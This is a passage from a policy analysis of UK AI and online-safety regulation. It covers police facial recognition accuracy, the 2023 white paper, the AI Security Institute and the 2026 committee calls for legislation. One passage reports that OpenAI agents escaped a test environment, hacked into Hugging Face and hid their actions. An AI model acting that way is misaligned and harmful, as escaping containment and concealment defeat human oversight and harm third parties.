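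Ministers could also influence platforms without the Bill. Philp told the committee that he had called in some platforms to complain about disinformation. He had complained to Twitter about posts from Russian embassy accounts denying the atrocities at Bucha in Ukraine. He had good reason to object to those posts, but users cannot know when a minister has privately asked a company to remove something.

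Philp's successor, Damian Collins, led for the government when the Bill returned to the Commons on 12 July 2022, as Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) shows. By December another minister, Paul Scully, was taking some clauses through committee for a second time, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). By then the government had decided to drop the duties to assess and address material that was legal but harmful to adults, though the largest platforms would still have to apply their own terms consistently. The Bill became law on 26 October 2023.

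### How police match faces

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for other photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score. The police choose a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score is above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software picks out the wrong person, but it also makes the software miss more of the people the police want to find.

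In live facial recognition, cameras in a public place scan the faces of everyone who walks past and compare them with a watchlist. An officer checks each possible match and decides whether to stop the person. Police use retrospective facial recognition after an incident. They take a still image from, say, a shop's CCTV and search for the face in a database, usually of custody photographs.

Philp wanted police to make much more use of both retrospective and live facial recognition. In his *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*, published on 29 October 2023, he encouraged chief constables to use retrospective searches routinely for every type of crime. He thought they could double the number of searches by May 2024, to more than 200,000 across England and Wales, and he was reviewing progress regularly. He set no target for arrests or for the share of matches that were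 correct. He also supported live recognition in places that attract large crowds, and said the government had committed £17.5 million to a system that could search all the image databases available to the police.

Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reported that police had kept hundreds of thousands of custody images of people who were never charged or were later cleared. Thirteen forces had denied using retrospective facial recognition in 2022, although Home Office figures showed they had made thousands of searches between them. Philp acknowledged that all 45 of the UK's territorial forces were now using it. A policy that waits for evidence of harm works badly if police forces do not disclose, or do not know, that they are using the technology.

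### The plan to search passport photographs

At a fringe event during the Conservative conference in October 2023, Philp proposed adding passport photographs to the search, partly to catch shoplifters. Computer Weekly reported that officers would be able to search several databases with the "click of one button". The passport database held images of more than 45 million people. According to The Record's *UK passport database to be used to identify suspects from CCTV footage*, Philp said that the police already had the authority to use the database and that a new platform would make this practical within two years.

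Campaigners, academics and the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales criticised the plan. Wilding and Hymas then revealed in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that forces had already made hundreds of such searches without telling the public.

Philp had retreated by March 2024. Replying to the campaign group Privacy International, Philp (2024) wrote that police could request passport searches on a limited basis, for the most serious investigations. He said that going further would require "significant policy work" and probably more consultation. He had not mentioned either requirement in the conference remarks that The Record reported.

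### How accurate the software was

Philp's main evidence that live facial recognition was safe came from the National Physical Laboratory, which published a test of the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in April 2023. The researchers put volunteers' photographs on watchlists and had the volunteers walk past police cameras. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of them. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than white or Asian people.

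Finding no statistically significant difference between groups does not prove that there is none. When false matches are this rare, a test produces too few of them to reveal anything but a large gap. Philp told police chiefs in October 2023 that the laboratory had given assurance about "the absence of gender or racial bias". By March 2024 he was using more careful wording, "no statistically significant demographic bias".

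An error rate of one in 6,000 can also mean a large share of alerts are wrong. Suppose 60,000 people walk past the cameras and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software would find about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than a third of the alerts would be false.

Real deployments seem to have gone better. Philp told MPs in January 2024 that two deployments in Croydon had produced 17 alerts, all accurate, and that police had arrested everyone flagged. About two weeks later, in a letter to the Labour MP Jess Phillips, *Criminal Justice Bill* (2024), he corrected this to 30 alerts, one of them false, and 15 arrests. He added that there had been only two false alerts in all of 2023.

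None of these figures covered the retrospective searches he wanted to double. When he wrote to police chiefs, he cited the laboratory's work to support live recognition, but for retrospective searches he gave examples of solved crimes and said the algorithms had improved hugely.

In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's test of the software that searched the Police National Database. The researchers searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software returned a match anyway. At a low threshold this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm.

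Officers are supposed to check each match, and they will catch many of the errors. But with a gap that large, many more innocent Black and Asian people than white people would come to investigators' attention for the same number of searches. Philp could not have known these results in 2023, but he set a target for searches without citing any test of the system used for them.

### Whether existing law was enough

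In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff. The court found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not ban the technology, and they accepted that its effect on Bridges was proportionate.

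The ruling on bias is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for evidence of harm. Equality law required the force to investigate whether the software might discriminate, and the force had not done so. Bridges therefore did not have to prove that the software discriminated.

Philp told Phillips that the court had set no specific level of accuracy for live facial recognition, and that the software had improved significantly since then. Both points may be correct, but more accurate software would not address the reasons the force lost, which were the discretion left to its officers and its failure to investigate.

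Philp gave a better answer in his letter to Privacy International, where he wrote that the police already worked within a "comprehensive legal framework" of common law powers and data protection, equality and human rights law, which the Information Commissioner's Office regulated. National guidance from the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, set out whom officers could look for and required them to delete the biometric data of anyone who did not match. He did not regard the process as automated decision-making, because officers made the final decision about every match.

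This applies the sector-based approach to the police. The guidance responded to the court's complaint about discretion, but the College can change it without a vote in Parliament. It is also not confined to suspects, as Philp confirmed to Phillips that police may in some circumstances use live facial recognition to look for possible witnesses.

Philp had been much less trusting of social media companies than he was of the police. A platform that preferred its own safety measures to Ofcom's would have to prove that they were as effective. With facial recognition, he treated existing safeguards as sufficient and left critics to show otherwise, even though a court had found serious failings in 2020.

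The Labour government that took office in July 2024 has moved away from Philp's position. In December 2025 the Home Office began a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition in law enforcement, including whether to create a new oversight body. The consultation closed in February 2026.

A search found no statement by Philp, now shadow Home Secretary, on the proposed framework, so it is unclear whether he still thinks existing law is enough. Since leaving DCMS, he has mostly discussed AI in relation to police work. For example, in the October 2023 letter he recommended tools to redact documents and to help control rooms decide which calls are urgent. The government published that letter three days before it hosted an international summit on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The search found no public comment from Philp, then or later,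 on frontier AI or the danger of people losing control of it.

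## What became of the approach, 2023–2026

In December 2026 Britain still had no general AI law or dedicated AI regulator. The ICO, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and others dealt with AI in their own fields, much as DCMS had proposed in July 2022. The main addition was the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models but cannot require companies to submit them. Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. The government replied that international agreement should come first.

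### The 2023 white paper

The white paper Philp had promised for early 2022 came out on 29 March 2023, when he was policing minister. Michelle Donelan, head of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented it. The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), kept most of the July 2022 design, including the focus on uses and the description of AI by its adaptiveness and autonomy. Ministers again rejected a dedicated regulator because they thought it would cause "complexity and confusion" and clash with Britain's existing expert bodies.

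Officials reduced the six principles to five by merging the one on safety with the one on security and robustness, because the two overlapped. They also expanded the principle on responsibility to cover how organisations govern their AI, but neither change made much practical difference.

The plans for coordination changed more. DCMS had proposed only a small coordinating layer, and many of the 130 or so people and organisations who responded wanted a stronger one. The government now proposed seven central functions, which it would run itself at first. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, and keep a register of AI risks across the economy. They would also watch for new developments in AI, support businesses testing new products, educate the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones.

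The government said the register would include risks of "high impact but low probability", such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence, a subject the July 2022 paper had dropped. Officials also planned to learn from industries that record near misses, which partly answers the question Philp had left open in 2021 of whether anything short of actual harm counts as evidence. However, the government added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

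Some regulators had complained that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles. The government therefore expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to them, after a trial period and when Parliament had time. A regulator would then have to show that it had considered fairness, for example, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. Ministers would drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement was working.

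The white paper gave the example of an imaginary recruitment company whose shortlisting software, much like the hiring tool in Leeds, might discriminate against candidates. The government would encourage the ICO, the equality commission and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write joint guidance on detecting bias and on how candidates could challenge a decision. This would help conscientious employers, but rejected applicants would gain little because the government said it was creating no new rights or routes to redress.

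Ministers also did not decide who should be liable for a general-purpose model, because they thought it was "too soon". They argued that making a business liable for a system it had merely bought might put it off using AI, while placing too much responsibility on the model's developer would hamper innovation. Both concerns are reasonable, but liability still fell wherever existing law placed it, and the government admitted that the result might prove unfair or ineffective.

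### The turn to frontier AI

Ministers soon took a different approach to general-purpose models. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

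The institute has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025. According to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (2026), the institute's main job is to test new types of model for harmful capabilities before and after release.

The institute examines what a model can do, even if the model has no particular use yet, whereas the 2022 design regulated uses. A model that can help a novice break into computer networks is dangerous whichever industry its customers work in, and no regulator of a single industry is well placed to discover that. In 2022 Whittlestone had asked for a central body to monitor AI progress, and the institute met much of that request.

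Testing also reduces the main problem with waiting for evidence of harm, because researchers can find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. But the institute can only advise, so if its staff and a company disagree about whether a model is safe to release, the company decides.

The government also committed more money to the new work than to regulators. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it offered regulators £10 million to build up their AI expertise, a tenth of what it had announced for the taskforce alone. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the institute's annual budget at about eight times the $10 million allocated to its American counterpart.

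### Binding rules promised and postponed

By February 2024 ministers were less sure that the sector-based approach could cope with the most capable models. Computer Weekly reported that they thought "highly capable" general-purpose systems challenged the approach because such systems cut across regulators' remits. They also thought voluntary measures might eventually prove inadequate. Ministers had used the label "pro-innovation" in 2022 to argue against new law, but the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* used it to make a case for binding requirements on the few companies building highly capable general-purpose systems.

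Ministers introduced neither these requirements nor the proposed duty on regulators to have due regard to the government's AI principles. They had, however, asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, as the law firm White & Case noted. Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation* describes a new government team that monitored risks across sectors and planned to consult on the risk register in 2024.

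Labour promised "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, and made a similar commitment in the King's Speech after it won the election. Rough found that it had not introduced the legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

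### Two committees ask for legislation

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, held ten evidence sessions on how AI affects people's rights and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Witnesses described systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and others that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them, so that some people harmed by AI could not get redress.

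The committee also thought that large technology companies had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems. Those organisations, such as the employer in Leeds, often have less money and are less able to find the fault. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever was best able to prevent the harm. The government had stated much the same principle in the white paper, but had declined to change the law to apply it. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties.

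Two months later, on 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on frontier AI. The committee was responding partly to events that summer. In one case, which Rough describes, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done.

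That incident is hard to fit into a system that regulates uses, because the agents were undergoing an internal evaluation, with no product on sale and no customer in a regulated industry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of adequate controls on training, containment and use inside a company before release.

Several other gaps concerned the AI Security Institute's dependence on goodwill. The government had no legal power to obtain access to models, and developers did not have to report incidents, provide evidence of safety before release or allow independent checks of their claims. Nobody had adequate powers to restrict or halt a dangerous model. The committee also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall the copies. The remaining gaps were undefined limits on acceptable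 risk, weak routes to compensation and poor protection for whistleblowers.

The committee's proposals included specific new laws and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty resembles what Philp had wanted for social media companies. The committee's members praised the institute but stressed that it was "not a regulator".

The committee also used the economic case for light regulation to argue for new safety laws. Drawing on OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that people would not adopt technology they did not trust. Lilian Edwards had made a similar point about the July 2022 paper. The committee's figure does not measure how much of the gain depends on new safety laws.

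### What ministers offered instead

The government at first answered that existing regulators could manage. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" open. He was blunter at Labour's conference, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

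In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports Narayan's argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayan said the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought he was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil claim rather than prosecution. In any case, a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would not cover a system built abroad and used in Britain.

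On 19 October the government nevertheless sought considerable new powers through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services and their suppliers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely than a bill.

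Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, describes much broader powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and sanction them if they refused. A developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith also objects that ministers introduced the powers so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine them.

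As she describes it, the clause would extend the sector-based approach considerably. It would still start from a use of AI, in this case in an essential service, but the government could follow the supply chain back to the model itself. That would fill part of the gap left in 2022. It would do less for the rejected job applicant, because the bill is about cyber security.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November. The magazine still called it a bill on 2 December.

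### Burnham's "Manchester compact"

Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, gave evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. He read out part of a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. The institute's staff believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that unless something changed, AI might improve too quickly for people to keep control of it. Companies were now using AI to build their next models, and the staff saw evidence that this was speeding up development.

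Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham proposed four principles:

1. People should be able to control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies.
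4. Developers should direct AI towards good purposes and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The 2022 principles also covered transparency and testing, but DCMS wrote them for regulators to interpret, whereas Burnham's principles were mainly for the companies building frontier models. Burnham's principles overlap a good deal with the business committee's list, as the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told him. Byrne also complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, which illustrates the weakness of checks that depend on a company's consent.

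Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester compact" at its November 2027 summit, under Britain's presidency. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee overseeing AI policy. Asked about a domestic AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In its reply to the human rights committee ten days earlier, the government had emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

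An international agreement would suit the problem better than a British law alone, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But it would take at least a year to reach, and Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to act before the summit. American support was uncertain. In September, Donald Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, ABC News reported. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

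### The EU AI Act

The EU chose to legislate, and its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. During the negotiations lawmakers also added rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had dealt with badly. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and, with some exceptions for open-source models, give technical information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The British business committee found that the UK lacked several of these duties.

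The rules for high-risk uses have been harder to put into practice. They were due to apply to most listed uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and national governments had to approve the change, so when the Leeds supplier must comply in Berlin depends on what they agreed. The delay supports the British argument that detailed rules are difficult to write in advance, though it is weaker evidence against the duties on model developers, which took effect on time.

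### The argument about access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the British approach on the BBC on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association, 2026). *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises his argument that Britain depended on advanced American systems and should avoid rules that made them harder to obtain. He called compulsory independent checks before release "counter-productive".

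Reynolds was right that Parliament cannot stop a company in California from training a dangerous model. But it can set conditions for selling one in Britain, and those conditions could address most of the gaps the committee identified. The main uncertainty is whether developers would accept the conditions or withhold their models.

Smith cites the best available figures, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which show that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI act, so something else must explain its 7 per cent, and the EU's AI Act may explain only part of the difference between the two figures. This suggests that a British law would do real but fairly small harm. The percentages could be misleading, though, because a short delay to a model that finds security flaws might do more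 damage than losing several minor releases.

Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the government's policy. Six days earlier, Burnham had made independent verification one of his four principles, and the October amendment would let ministers require tests of foreign models. Verification could be voluntary or wait for an international agreement, and ministers might use the new power only after an incident. But if the mere prospect of British testing would drive American companies away, the amendment carries the same risk.

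Philp had made a similar argument when he warned the Lords that excessive regulation would drive firms to other countries. He was worried about companies leaving Britain, whereas Reynolds feared that foreign companies would not sell there. The similarity is poor evidence of Philp's influence, because ministers had rejected a general AI law in 2018, three years before he took the technology brief, and Labour had its own reasons for keeping the existing regulators. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute, the part of the system that departs furthest from the 2022 design.
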